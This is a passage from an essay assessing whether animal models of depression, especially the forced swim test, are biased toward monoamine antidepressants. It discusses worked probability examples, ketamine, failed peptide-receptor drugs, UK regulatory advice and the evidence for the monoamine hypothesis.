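| A monoamine antidepressant passes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| An effective drug of another kind passes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| An effective drug of another kind fails | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 11% |
| A monoamine drug that does not relieve depression passes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |
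| A monoamine drug that does not relieve depression fails | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |

Testing one effective antidepressant that does not act on monoamines, or one monoamine drug that does not help depressed patients, does more to separate hypotheses A and B than testing any number of further monoamine antidepressants. A and B predict opposite results for each of those two drugs.

The ten monoamine drugs still provide evidence against a further hypothesis, that the test has nothing to do with antidepressants and passes any drug with probability 0.3. Ten passes favour both A and B over this hypothesis by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to 1. Ten closely related tricyclics would not really be independent, so the true figure would be much lower, but it could still be large. Known-treatment validation can thus give excellent evidence that a test detects drugs like the known ones, which is a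 good part of what Robinson and Stanford are defending, but it gives no evidence about whether the test detects anything else.

Ordinary negative controls are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that an anxiety drug, like those that had no effect in Porsolt's 1978 experiments, neither raises monoamines nor relieves depression. It fails the test with probability 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, so its failure multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1.1. Even ten such failures would multiply them by only about 3.2, less than a single pass by an effective drug of another kind. The anxiety drugs usefully show that the test does not pass everything, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it is a monoamine detector.

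The test might also pass nearly every drug, in which case an effective drug of another kind would pass too. If it passes any drug with probability 0.9, a pass by the new kind of drug is as likely as it is under A, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pass doesn't favour either hypothesis. Each anxiety drug that fails the test does favour A, by 9 to 1 over the permissive test. A researcher who wants to rule out both rivals to A needs more than one kind of check.

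We can use the same invented numbers to estimate how a biased test would affect a company's pipeline. Suppose 100 compounds would all relieve depression, 50 by raising monoamines and 50 in some other way. If B is true, about 45 of the monoamine drugs and about 10 of the others pass, so the others fall from half of the total to 18 per cent. Suppose the company then puts the survivors through a second test with the same bias, and assume for simplicity that its errors are independent of the first test's. About 40 monoamine drugs and 2 others remain, so the others make up only about 5 per cent.

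This is a milder version of Hendrie and Pickles's loop. The process can still produce something new, though it rarely does, and no step in it is a logical error. Understanding Animal Research says that companies rarely if ever use the forced swim test on its own, but the additional tests may not help, because they can't recover a compound that the company has already dropped.

### Electroconvulsive shock

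The example so far has assumed that all the validation drugs worked alike. The real validation of the forced swim test also included electroconvulsive shock, which appears to contradict the charge that researchers had checked the test only against drugs of one type.

Whether the shocks' success supports A depends on what they do to the brain. If they relieve depression without raising monoamine signalling, they are like the effective drug of another kind in the example, and their success favours A by 4.5 to 1. If they also raise monoamine signalling, they should pass under both hypotheses, and the ratio drops to 1. Repeated shocks do change how rats respond to drugs that stimulate dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin receptors, so the second possibility is serious, although a change in response is not the same as a rise in signalling.

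A researcher who thought the two possibilities equally likely would put the chance of a pass under B halfway between 0.9 and 0.2, at 0.55. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.55, or about 1.6, so a pass is weak evidence for A, raising its probability from 50 to 62 per cent.

Sleep deprivation also shortened immobility, which raises a similar question. Frazer and Morilak note that depriving depressed patients of sleep can halve the severity of their illness within a day. Rats and patients both respond quickly, so the match is closer in that respect than it is for the drugs, but the rats lost only REM sleep. Sleep loss probably also affects the monoamines.

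More interesting surroundings also helped the rats. This result is harder to use for validation, because such surroundings are not a standard treatment with a known effect in patients and could make an animal more active in the water for many reasons.

These findings weaken the accusation that the forced swim test rested only on monoamine drugs, but they do little to rule out a bias toward some drugs over others. A company screening compounds needs to know whether the test will detect an unfamiliar molecule, and the success of electric shocks is rather indirect evidence of that. The seizures that the shocks cause also have widespread effects on the brain. One effect might shorten immobility while another lifts depression, just as BDNF and the standard drugs seem to produce the same result in rats through different mechanisms.

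Porsolt's group included the shocks among the results that established the model, so later researchers can't count them as a fresh test. They need a treatment that wasn't used to establish the model, and ideally a prediction written down before they see the result. Otherwise they can too easily adjust the water depth, the dose or the scoring until the treatment works, and then call the result a success for the model.

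### Making the evidence independent

A held-out treatment must work by a different mechanism from the validation drugs. A compound with a new chemical structure does not qualify if it still blocks serotonin reuptake. The treatment's effect in patients must also be known. BDNF works by a different mechanism, but its effect in patients was unknown, so its success in rats could not show whether the test was valid.

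The second requirement is a negative control that shares the old drugs' mechanism. Amphetamine is a fairly good candidate because it raises dopamine and noradrenaline signalling but is not an established treatment for depression. It also reduces immobility, so a laboratory that skips the open-arena comparison would get the result that counts most heavily against A in the table.

The arena, however, identifies amphetamine by its effect on movement, so a drug that raised monoamines without making animals restless would still get through even if it did nothing for depression. The triple monoamine uptake inhibitor NS2359, which Borsini lists among compounds with disappointing clinical results, could serve as a control of this kind, provided the trials were good enough to show that it doesn't work. A trial can also fail because the dose was wrong or the patients on placebo improved a lot.

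Other depression models have also been tested with negative controls. *The chronic mild stress (CMS) model of depression* reports that in early research the model responded to a wide range of antidepressants and to electroconvulsive shock, but not to drugs that don't work in patients. The antidepressants also had to be given repeatedly, as they are in the clinic. This is a better record than a list of successful drugs alone. How far it counts against a monoamine bias depends on whether the ineffective drugs raised monoamines, for the same reason that anxiety drugs told us little about the forced swim test.

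The evidence about patients must also come from somewhere other than the model. Stanford observes in Understanding Animal Research that every drug with a beneficial effect on depression has changed the animals' behaviour in the same way. If the test is the gateway she describes, this pattern doesn't show whether it detects antidepressants in general or only one type, because nearly all the drugs that reach patients have already passed it. Those drugs can reveal the test's false positives, but not the effective drugs it misses.

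Drugs that doctors discover by other means do not have this problem. Imipramine and iproniazid came from observations of patients, and the same route could provide new held-out treatments, since the rat test would not have screened them first. Holsboer's recommendation to move candidates into human research faster would also help. A company that gave patients a few compounds that had failed the animal test, as well as those that had passed, could estimate how many effective drugs the test was rejecting. That would be expensive, and giving sick people compounds with no sign of efficacy would be ethically difficult.

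In animals, researchers can look for a measure whose link to depression does not depend on drugs. Hales and colleagues describe one based on depressed people's tendency to interpret ambiguous information negatively. In the rat version, which another group introduced, rats learn to press a lever for a reward after one tone and to leave it alone after another to avoid punishment. The experimenter then plays tones in between. Rats that had lived in unpredictable housing pressed less often and more slowly, as though they expected the worse outcome. Because people can do a similar task, researchers can compare the two species without giving either an antidepressant.

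The drug results are then informative, and so far they have been mixed. A single dose of fluoxetine had no effect on the rats' judgements. A single dose of reboxetine, which blocks noradrenaline reuptake, made them less inclined to expect a reward, although comparable treatment in people had produced more positive judgements. Repeated doses of fluoxetine seemed to make the rats more inclined to expect a reward, but not reliably. Hales and colleagues could not explain the reboxetine result and wanted more studies before deciding whether the task could evaluate antidepressants.

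## Whether the tests favoured drugs like the existing ones

The best-documented case of the animal tests missing effective antidepressants involves a group of monoamine drugs. If the tests favoured monoamine drugs, we would expect them to have missed effective antidepressants of other kinds.

### Rescoring the forced swim test

Fluoxetine is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), a drug that blocks the reuptake of serotonin and has little effect on noradrenaline. SSRIs became the most widely prescribed antidepressants, but Porsolt's original procedure often failed to detect them in rats. In 1995 Detke, Rickels and Lucki published a revised version that did detect them.

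They doubled the depth of the water, from about 15 to 30 centimetres, so that a rat could no longer steady itself by resting its tail or hind feet on the bottom. They also replaced stopwatch timing of immobility with a scoring method in which the observer notes every five seconds whether the rat is climbing, swimming or immobile, which gives 60 observations in a five-minute test. *Angelica gigas ameliorate depression-like symptoms in rats following chronic corticosterone injection*, which uses the three categories, defines climbing as upward movements of the forepaws along the wall and swimming as movement around the cylinder. SSRIs made the rats swim more, drugs that mainly raise noradrenaline made them climb more, and both kinds of drug reduced immobility. Other laboratories adopted the deeper water and the five-second scoring, and *Young-Adult Male Rats' Vulnerability to Chronic Mild Stress*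 uses both.

This repair was sensible because trials had shown that SSRIs relieve depression, so a test that failed to detect them was faulty. But once researchers have adjusted a test until it detects SSRIs, its success with SSRIs is no longer evidence that it can detect anything else.

Researchers could also revise the test only because doctors were already prescribing the drugs. If a compound with an unfamiliar mechanism had failed the original test in 1980, nobody would have had a reason to deepen the water. The new scoring is also based on the distinction between drugs that act on serotonin and drugs that act on noradrenaline. A drug that acted on neither could still pass by reducing immobility, but nobody designed the revision with such a drug in mind.

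Researchers can still vary the test's conditions considerably. The Animals in Science Committee, which advises the UK government, reviewed 18 research licences that allowed the test in its *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023). Where the licences gave a water temperature, it ranged from 16 to 30 °C, with little or no explanation of how the researchers had chosen it.

Fluoxetine's history also weakens the case against the animal models. Eli Lilly's scientists chose it by measuring how well compounds blocked serotonin reuptake in preparations of rat brain. A company that selects compounds this way will end up with monoamine drugs whatever animal tests it runs afterwards. So these chemical assays probably caused some of the sameness that Hendrie and Pickles blame on the models.

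### Drugs of other kinds that passed and then failed

If Hendrie and Pickles are right, drugs that don't act on monoamines should rarely pass the animal tests. At least three groups of such drugs passed and reached patients. These drugs all block receptors for peptides, short chains of amino acids that some nerve cells use as messengers.

One group of drugs blocks the CRF1 receptor for corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), which sets off the body's hormonal response to stress. According to *Role of Corticotropin Releasing Factor in the Neuroimmune Mechanisms of Depression*, the CRF1 antagonist E2508 shortened immobility in the rat forced swim test. But *Depressive disorders* reports that CRF1 antagonists did not work consistently in animals, and that none has completed a definitive late-stage trial successfully. It names verucerfont, pexacerfont and GW876008 as CRF1 antagonists that companies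 tried in depression. Because the animal results were mixed, these drugs are a weaker example of animal tests misleading companies than people sometimes suggest.

The second group blocks the V1b receptor for vasopressin, another hormone involved in the stress response. Sanofi's V1b antagonist SSR149415 reduced immobility in rats, but the company's placebo-controlled trials did not convincingly show that it relieved depression.

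The NK1 antagonists have the fullest record. They block the receptor for substance P, a peptide that nerve cells release under stress. Hafizi, Chandra and Cowen report in *Neurokinin-1 receptor antagonists as novel antidepressants* that the drugs looked promising in animal experiments and early trials, but that larger trials found no evidence of efficacy.

The early promise came mostly from a trial that Merck's researchers published in 1998. They gave about 200 depressed patients the NK1 antagonist MK-869, the SSRI paroxetine or a placebo for six weeks. MK-869 did better than the placebo and about as well as paroxetine. Merck then tested the drug, by then called aprepitant, in five larger randomised, double-blind trials, which lasted eight weeks each and which Keller and colleagues reported in 2006. Neither 80 nor 160 milligrams a day did better than the placebo, but paroxetine did in the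 trials that included it.

*Exploring neurokinin-1 receptor antagonism for depression with structurally differentiated inhibitors*, published in 2025, reported that two new NK1 antagonists both reduced depression-like behaviour in several mouse models. Aprepitant had also looked promising in animals, so these results are weak evidence that the new compounds will help patients.

The animal tests may still have correctly predicted the effects of some of these drugs. In *Innovative Drugs to Treat Depression*, Belzung (2014) concluded that some of the failures came from unsuitable animal models and others from clinical trials that missed real effects because they used the wrong dose or the wrong patients.

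For aprepitant, the paroxetine results rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, because the trials that included paroxetine were able to detect an ordinary antidepressant. It is harder to rule out that the dose was too low. *Depression as a Neuroendocrine Disorder* describes research suggesting that an NK1 antagonist must block nearly all of the brain's NK1 receptors to work, and reports that casopitant and orvepitant, which block more of them than aprepitant does, succeeded in isolated trials. This could be right, but researchers proposed it after the main trials had failed, and a weak drug, or an ineffective one tested in enough trials, would also be expected to have a few isolated successes.

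Belzung's question affects what the three groups show about bias. In the earlier invented example, hypothesis A was that a test detects whatever relieves depression, and hypothesis B was that it detects raised monoamine signalling. If an NK1 antagonist relieves depression and the trials missed it, its pass raises the probability of A from 50 to 82 per cent, as a pass by any effective drug of another kind would. If the drug does nothing for depression, it passes with probability 0.1 under A and 0.2 under B, so its pass lowers the probability of A to 33 per cent. But a pass is then unlikely under both hypotheses, and a test that passes nearly everything would explain it better than either.

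So these drugs show that animal tests could find more than variants of the old antidepressants. It is unclear whether the tests detect old and new mechanisms equally well, because nobody knows how many other drugs with new mechanisms failed them.

### A count of 109 compounds

In *The forced swim test has poor accuracy for identifying novel antidepressants*, Trunnell and Carvalho (2021) identified 109 compounds that major drug companies had put through the forced swim test and looked for evidence that each one worked in people. Researchers had explored only 28 per cent of them, about 31 compounds, for antidepressant effects in humans. The test appeared to have predicted efficacy correctly for three compounds, but regulators have not approved any of them for any type of depression.

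Trunnell works for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which campaigns against the test, and Carvalho is at the University of Lisbon. PETA (2021) publicised the result in a press release and said that the compounds came from 15 companies and that the experiments used more than 15,000 animals. The authors' stake in the result is a reason to check how they chose and classified the compounds, but it does not make the count wrong.

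The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether the other 72 per cent of the compounds relieve depression. Companies abandon drugs because of side effects, cost or a change of strategy, as well as because they don't work. The Animals in Science Committee likewise notes that companies have many reasons for not using candidate drugs as they originally intended. Approval also requires more than efficacy. A retrospective count like this can include only the compounds its authors could find, which may differ from those that companies never wrote about.

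Three successes among about 31 compounds is still a low success rate, and it is fair evidence that a good result in the swim test does not make a compound a likely antidepressant. But the bias claim is about effective drugs that the test rejects, and the success rate doesn't count them. An unbiased test would also produce mostly failures if very few of the compounds that companies make relieve depression.

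### Effective drugs that the test rejects

Researchers discover a false positive when the drug fails in a trial, but they usually miss a false negative because no patient ever takes the drug.

A second example with invented numbers shows how large the hidden loss could be. A company has 1,000 compounds, of which 20 would relieve depression, ten by the old monoamine mechanism and ten by some new one. Its animal test passes 90 per cent of the effective old-mechanism drugs, 30 per cent of the effective new ones and 10 per cent of the ineffective compounds.

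| Compounds | Number | Pass | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, old mechanism | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Effective, new mechanism | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Ineffective | 980 | 98 | 882 |
| All | 1,000 | 110 | 890 |

The company runs trials of all 110 drugs that passed, and we assume the trials always give the right answer. It finds 12 effective drugs, and 9 of them work by the old mechanism.

A test's sensitivity is the proportion of effective drugs that it passes. When the company checks its test against antidepressants already on the market, all of which use the old mechanism, it gets a sensitivity of 0.9. The true sensitivity, across effective drugs with either the old or the new mechanism, is 12 out of 20, or 0.6. The test rejected eight drugs that would have worked, seven of which use the new mechanism.

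In this example, only 2 per cent of the company's compounds were effective to begin with, against 11 per cent of those that passed, so the test improved its chances more than fivefold. But the test still yields about eight trial failures for every success. Trunnell and Carvalho's three in 31 is therefore compatible with a test that helps companies choose compounds, although their 109 compounds were all those tested, not only those that passed.

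The mix of successes doesn't show whether the test is biased either. Nine old drugs and three new ones might mean that the test misses most new drugs. But the trials would have produced about the same result if the test had a sensitivity of 0.9 for both kinds and the company's chemists had made ten effective old-mechanism drugs and only three or four new ones. Hendrie and Pickles blame the animal models for the shortage of new antidepressants, but chemists may have made few effective drugs with new mechanisms, and we can't tell from the drugs that passed which explanation is right.

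The company could find out by testing some of the rejected compounds in patients, but it would need to test a great many because only 8 of the 890 would work. A random sample of 50 would have about a 37 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

The useful cases are effective drugs that reached patients without having to pass the test first.

### Ketamine

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein through which the messenger glutamate excites nerve cells. Doctors had used it for decades before anyone tested it properly in depression. In 2000 Berman and colleagues reported a double-blind trial in which seven patients received a low dose of ketamine on one day and salt water on another. Their depression improved over the three days after the ketamine. In 2006 Zarate and colleagues gave a single dose to 18 patients who had not improved on other antidepressants.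 They improved within two hours, and the effect lasted about a week. Regulators have since approved esketamine, one of the two mirror-image forms of ketamine.

Researchers discovered ketamine's antidepressant effect in patients, but animal work had helped to prompt the search. In 1990 Trullas and Skolnick found that drugs that reduce NMDA receptor activity shortened the time mice spent immobile in the forced swim test. The test had therefore responded to a new mechanism ten years before the first trial of ketamine for depression. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against a strict bias towards drugs that act on monoamines.

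The evidence would be stronger if the test could also tell NMDA antagonists that relieve depression from those that don't. Viktorov, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022) concluded from experiments with normal animals that the forced swim and tail suspension tests predict poorly for these drugs, in *A systematic review of studies investigating the acute effects of N-methyl-D-aspartate receptor*. Emma Robinson, a co-author, had earlier defended the tests against Hendrie and Pickles.

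Laboratories usually test an animal 30 to 60 minutes after the last injection. Pałucha-Poniewiera (2026), in *Investigation of Potential Therapeutic Effects of New Rapid-Acting Antidepressant Drugs*, argues that this schedule suits the older drugs but is not justified for ketamine, which may still be affecting the animal's movement and perception at that point. Researchers therefore moved the test to 24 hours after a single dose. Ketamine shortens immobility at that point, and in some experiments for several days afterwards, while a single dose of an older antidepressant does not. In one mouse experiment, ketamine worked in the tail suspension test for up to three days and desipramine for only 30 minutes. In another, other NMDA antagonists did not produce the 24-hour effect, so the later test may distinguish ketamine from them better than the usual one does.

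As with the SSRIs, researchers adjusted the test to suit a drug they already knew worked. The adjustment may be correct, but researchers now search for other rapid-acting antidepressants by looking for ketamine's pattern of effects. A company that relied only on the 24-hour test would reject fluoxetine. It might also reject a new drug that worked quickly by some other route and had no detectable effect in mice a day later. Pałucha-Poniewiera recommends testing at both times, which would at least avoid replacing a bias towards imipramine-like drugs with one towards ketamine-like drugs.

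Two other drugs help to check this, because researchers have evidence of their effects in patients and neither works the way ketamine does. Psilocybin, the active substance in certain mushrooms, acts on serotonin receptors. In an experiment that Pałucha-Poniewiera describes, mice went through social defeat, in which repeated attacks by a larger, more aggressive mouse lead them to avoid other mice. One dose of psilocybin or ketamine restored their interest in other mice within 24 hours, and the effect lasted at least 14 days. Fluoxetine needed two weeks of daily doses. This matches how quickly the drugs work in patients, although the experimenters already knew that.

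Scopolamine, a drug for motion sickness, blocks the messenger acetylcholine. Willner had classed such drugs as false positives in the forced swim test. Furey and Drevets reported in 2006, from a placebo-controlled trial, that scopolamine relieved depression, and fairly quickly. If that result holds, scopolamine was a true positive, and pharmacologists had been wrong to believe it ineffective. The NC3Rs' *Position paper* (2024), from the UK's national centre for reducing and replacing animal experiments, raises a similar doubt about stimulants. Stimulants also pass the swim test and usually count as false positives, but doctors have used them to improve mood in elderly people and in palliative care.

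Ketamine has given less consistent results in the stress models, which many researchers trust more than the screening tests. In most experiments with chronic mild stress, a single dose restored the animals' preference for sugar water, in some cases for a week. In one rat experiment, 15 milligrams per kilogram did not change that preference, though it did bring stress hormones back to normal. In another experiment, the preference was unchanged in mice six days after a dose, even though the males did better in the forced swim test. A dose of 20 milligrams per kilogram also failed in rats after social defeat. A laboratory that had run only one of these negative experiments on an unknown compound could easily have dropped a drug that works.

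This evidence includes no clear example of a new kind of antidepressant that failed the tests outright and then worked in patients. It also can't show how well the tests detect drugs with new mechanisms, because only a handful of drugs came to notice through patients, and researchers ran many of the animal experiments after learning what the drugs do in people. The tests plausibly favour drugs like the existing ones, though nobody knows how strongly. They do not detect only those drugs.

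### Animals that do not respond to antidepressants

A model validated by its response to standard antidepressants is badly suited to studying the many patients for whom those drugs fail. Levinstein and Samuels (2014), in *Mechanisms underlying the antidepressant response and treatment resistance*, describe a large American study in which only 28 per cent of patients recovered on the SSRI citalopram, as measured by the usual rating scale. About a third had still not recovered after up to four rounds of treatment. Psychiatrists generally call depression treatment-resistant when at least two suitable antidepressants have failed.

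Planchez, Surget and Belzung (2019) argue in *Animal models of major depression* that requiring a model to respond to current drugs favours similar molecules and also holds back models of treatment resistance. In their view, such a model should not respond to conventional antidepressants but should respond to treatments that help resistant patients, such as esketamine or electrical brain stimulation.

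Some experiments already supported Borsini's proposal to work with animals that resist the drugs. Jayatissa and colleagues stressed rats for several weeks until they drank less sugar water, then gave them the SSRI escitalopram. Some rats began drinking more of it again and others did not. The rats that recovered also regained the production of new nerve cells, which stress had suppressed. A later comparison of the two groups' brains identified a protein, DRP-2, as a possible marker of resistance.

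Diet can produce a similar split. Isingrini and colleagues fed stressed mice either normal or high-fat food, and fluoxetine reversed the effects of stress only in the mice on normal food. Samuels and colleagues gave mice the stress hormone corticosterone and then an antidepressant. Some of the treated mice were still slow to start eating in an unfamiliar place when hungry, and these mice also responded less to the drug in the forced swim test. They differed from the mice that responded well in the activity of many genes in the dentate gyrus, part of a brain region involved in memory and mood.

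These experiments have so far produced candidate markers and pathways rather than treatments. Levinstein and Samuels concede that resistance to several drugs is very difficult to study in rodents, so most of this work concerns animals that fail to respond to one. A large share of ordinary patients also fail to respond to one drug. *Transcriptional profiles of antidepressant resistance across the corticolimbic pathway*, published in 2026, compares gene activity in the brains of chronically stressed mice to identify what distinguishes a successful response from an unsuccessful one.

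The Wistar Kyoto rat comes closest to what Planchez and colleagues ask for. Researchers noticed the strain's depression-like behaviour by chance rather than breeding for it, and the behaviour persists despite long treatment with standard antidepressants. Pałucha-Poniewiera reports that ketamine quickly restored stressed Wistar Kyoto rats' interest in sugar water. Researchers did not choose the strain for its response to ketamine, so this result is a small success for the model. The evidence would be stronger if the strain also responded to other treatments that help treatment-resistant patients and did not respond to some that don't.

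### Official positions

The Animals in Science Committee advised the UK government in 2023 to refuse licences to use the forced swim test as a model of depression or to study anxiety and its treatment. It thought the test might still be justifiable for screening potential antidepressants and for research on stress. It found no reliable and accepted alternative that doesn't use animals.

The committee bases the screening test on the premise that every treatment with established efficacy in people should reduce the animals' immobility. It lists published experiments in which each class of licensed antidepressant did so, including tianeptine, agomelatine and ketamine, which it groups apart from the monoamine classes. The list gives examples of success, so it can't show how often the same drugs failed in other laboratories. The committee calls the procedure a "black-box test", because nobody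 knows why it works, and accepts that it may wrongly reject new kinds of antidepressant. It proposes revalidating the test continually as new treatments emerge, which will work only if some of those treatments reach patients without first having to pass the test.

In a 2024 paper, the NC3Rs calls the use of the test as a model of depression "indefensible" and says that nobody has proved its sensitivity to drugs with new modes of action. The paper also warns of false positives among antipsychotic and anxiety drugs, and notes that regulators do not require the test. It says that an effective new treatment that failed in the test would further weaken the case for the test's predictive validity. The SSRIs came close to being such a treatment in the 1990s, and researchers responded by changing the test.

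The NC3Rs has funded work on replacements, including tests of how rodents interpret ambiguous signals. The paper reports that this approach has detected both traditional antidepressants and ketamine, and has distinguished between them. If other laboratories confirm the finding, there would be better evidence that such a test can detect more than one kind of antidepressant than there was for the forced swim test when companies adopted it.

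The UK may stop licensing the forced swim test. According to PETA's *Good News! Minister Signals End for Forced Swim Test in the UK*, Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the organisation in a meeting that his department intends to grant no new licences and that the last existing ones will expire in 2028. PETA was still waiting for him to put the commitment in writing.

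## From drug response to a theory of cause: the monoamine hypothesis

The monoamine hypothesis is older than most of the animal models that critics accuse of propping it up. Joseph Schildkraut, a psychiatrist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, published its best-known early version in 1965, twelve years before Porsolt's group published the forced swim test.

### Schildkraut's hypothesis

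Schildkraut had been studying patients who responded to imipramine. In a recollection published by INHN, a network devoted to the history of psychiatric drug research, he explained that they interested him because the biochemist Julius Axelrod had discovered that imipramine blocks the reuptake of noradrenaline. Schildkraut noticed that clinical psychiatrists and laboratory pharmacologists rarely talked to each other, so he wrote a review to connect their work.

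*The Catecholamine Hypothesis of Affective Disorders* (Schildkraut, 1965) proposed that some, and perhaps all, depressions are associated with a shortage of catecholamines, particularly noradrenaline, at receptors in the brain, and that elation may be associated with an excess. The evidence came mostly from pharmacological experiments on animals. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors raised the amount of noradrenaline in the brain, and imipramine and similar drugs strengthened its effects. Reserpine, which doctors believed could cause depression, depleted it.

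He recommended the hypothesis as a way of organising what psychiatrists knew about mood-altering drugs, but he did not claim to have proved it. The clinical studies were few and inconclusive, and he warned that nobody could rigorously work out the nature of the illness from how the drugs act.

Two years later the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen made a similar case for serotonin. According to *Fifty years on* (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023), much of his evidence also came from the drugs, which recent animal experiments had shown to strengthen serotonin's action. Coppen warned that the drugs' effects might be "therapeutic manoeuvres" unrelated to the cause of most depressions. Both men had therefore seen from the start that the drugs' effects might not reveal the cause of depression.

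### Aspirin and insulin

A treatment can work without replacing something the patient lacks. Aspirin relieves headaches, for example, but a shortage of aspirin doesn't cause them. The comparison with the monoamine hypothesis is not exact, because the brain makes monoamines but not aspirin, so a monoamine shortage is at least possible.

The same inference gives the right answer for insulin. Insulin relieves type 1 diabetes, and a lack of insulin causes it. But doctors know the cause because patients have too little insulin before treatment, and because animals develop diabetes when researchers remove the pancreas, which makes insulin. The patients' response to treatment would not have been enough to establish it.

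The equivalent evidence for depression would show that patients have too little monoamine signalling before treatment, that reducing it makes healthy people depressed, and that the drugs work by raising monoamines. If only the last claim is true, raising monoamine signalling is one way to relieve depression, but the original fault could be almost anywhere. That conclusion is useful to a drug company, but it doesn't explain what causes depression.

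Even the weaker conclusion has had difficulties. *Serotonin and Depression* reports that high doses of L-tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, greatly increased serotonin in the brain but did not relieve depression. *From Serotonin to Neuroplasticity* describes the licensed antidepressant tianeptine as making the serotonin transporter more active. This protein carries serotonin back into the nerve cell, and SSRIs block it. If that description is right, drugs with opposite effects on serotonin reuptake both relieve depression.

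The same inference, applied to newer drugs, points to other causes. Zuranolone, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2023 for depression after childbirth, strengthens the action of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. Ketamine blocks a receptor for glutamate. Inferring the cause from each treatment would mean concluding that depression is a lack of monoamines, a lack of GABA signalling and an excess of glutamate signalling. Each might be true of some patients, but then none would be the cause of depression in general.

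### Reserpine

Monoamine oxidase inhibitors raise monoamines and relieve depression. Reserpine seemed to supply the missing evidence that lowering monoamines makes people depressed, so the two kinds of drug together made a neat case for the monoamine hypothesis.

The clinical reports began in the early 1950s. *The effects of reserpine on depression* (Strawbridge, Javed and colleagues, 2022) describes five patients who took large doses of reserpine for high blood pressure and developed sadness, fatigue and suicidal thoughts. The symptoms ended when they stopped taking it, and patients on other blood-pressure drugs did not have them.

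By 1984 Willner doubted that reserpine often caused depression. He cited a 1972 analysis by Goodwin and colleagues, which argued that true depressions might have occurred in as few as 5 per cent of patients, and that most of those who became depressed had been depressed before. Very high doses might cause depression more often, but this was unconfirmed. The doubt mattered to Willner because reserpine reversal, the old screening test, could resemble depression only if reserpine caused depression in people.

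If reserpine mostly triggers depression in people who have been depressed before, losing monoamines may bring the illness back without having caused it in the first place.

Strawbridge and colleagues later collected 35 studies that compared people on reserpine with people not taking it, or the same people before and after treatment. Eleven studies suggested that reserpine made depression worse, 13 found no effect and 11 suggested that it helped. The team rated 30 of the 35 as being at high risk of bias.

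In the pooled data, 23 per cent of people without psychiatric illness became depressed on reserpine and 1 per cent on placebo. Among psychiatric patients the figures were 27 and 10 per cent. But the placebo figures come from far fewer people and only some of the studies, so the comparison loses much of the protection that randomisation gives. Most studies also relied on unvalidated measures of depression, and reserpine can cause sedation and akathisia, a distressing restlessness that doctors may mistake for a mood disorder.

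In one experiment, 18 healthy volunteers took reserpine, two antipsychotics or a placebo. Reserpine raised depression scores significantly more than the others did, but only to an average of 3.3 on the Hamilton scale, where clinicians usually consider scores up to 7 normal. By contrast, two small placebo-controlled trials found less depression on reserpine. But no study that suggested a benefit lasted longer than six months, and early observers thought depression might take at least six weeks to appear.

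Reserpine may well lower mood in some people, particularly over long periods. But the monoamine hypothesis had used this record as evidence that losing monoamines causes depression, and the record is too inconsistent to show that.

### How animal models could entrench the theory

A laboratory could come to support the monoamine hypothesis without making an obvious mistake. Suppose it accepts a stress procedure as a depression model because imipramine reverses the resulting changes in the animals' behaviour. It then finds altered noradrenaline signalling in their brains and reports this as a finding about depression. If imipramine works only on states that involve altered monoamine signalling, the laboratory would have rejected any procedure that didn't cause it. It would therefore find altered signalling in its animals whether or not most depressed people have it.

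Part of this account is documented. Researchers validated early models with known antidepressants. In six of the eighteen procedures Willner reviewed, the experimenter also gives the animal a drug or chemical that acts directly on monoamines, such as reserpine, amphetamine or dopa. Experiments using those six procedures were bound to produce information about monoamines.

Willner also describes how the drugs' effects on brain chemistry guided the choice of newer models. Researchers had found that repeated antidepressant treatment produces chemical changes in the brain that a single dose does not. They then looked for situations in which animals' behaviour changed over a similar period.

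One of the older procedures shows how misleading an animal's response can be. Most antidepressants strengthen most effects of amphetamine, including its effect on how hard rats work for electrical stimulation of the brain. They appear to do this by slowing the liver's breakdown of amphetamine, so that more of it reaches the brain. The stronger response could easily be mistaken for evidence that antidepressants amplify monoamine signalling in circuits for pleasure.

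Critics infer that such results made psychiatrists more confident in the monoamine hypothesis. This is plausible, but documenting it would require showing that defenders of the hypothesis relied on results from those animals. Hendrie and Pickles claim in The Conversation that companies built drug discovery around the hypothesis, which would explain how the theory influenced the tests, but not how the tests supported the theory.

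In *The Structure of Psychopharmacological Revolutions*, Healy (1987) offered another explanation for the theory's survival. He argued that the amine hypotheses outlasted the disproof of their original premises because they served as a paradigm, Thomas Kuhn's term for a framework that scientists work within. He considered them refutable in principle but not in practice. Schildkraut had recommended his hypothesis as a frame of reference, and in Healy's account psychiatrists used it as one for too long. The theory could have survived this way without any depression models.

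### The delay before the drugs help

SSRIs quickly raise serotonin in the gaps between nerve cells, but patients usually need weeks to recover. If a shortage of serotonin were the whole problem, correcting it should help sooner.

The delay is shorter than psychiatrists used to think. Frazer and Morilak describe analyses by Stassen and colleagues in which improvement, defined as a fall of at least 20 per cent in a patient's Hamilton score, began after about 13 days on average. Differences between drug and placebo emerged within five days and were greatest at around day 14. In another trial, mood and slowed movement improved within three to seven days in patients who eventually responded to desipramine. The usual scales cover the previous week, which makes early changes hard to date. Full response can still take up to three months, and Frazer and Morilak knew of no evidence that these drugs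 start to help within a day.

A shortage theory is also compatible with some delay. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a review from March 2026, explains that serotonin cells carry receptors that detect serotonin and reduce the cells' firing. At the start of treatment, these receptors may limit how much an SSRI raises serotonin. So the delay counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that serotonin is irrelevant.

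### The 2022 review and its critics

*The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) examined the evidence in people through an umbrella review, which mainly summarises existing reviews. It covered 17 publications in six areas of research and excluded animal studies.

| Evidence | What Moncrieff and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Serotonin and its breakdown product in body fluids | No association with depression; lower blood serotonin in women taking antidepressants |
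| A type of serotonin receptor called 5-HT1A | No difference, or fewer receptors in depressed people; very low certainty |
| The serotonin transporter | Possibly less of it in some brain areas; very low certainty |
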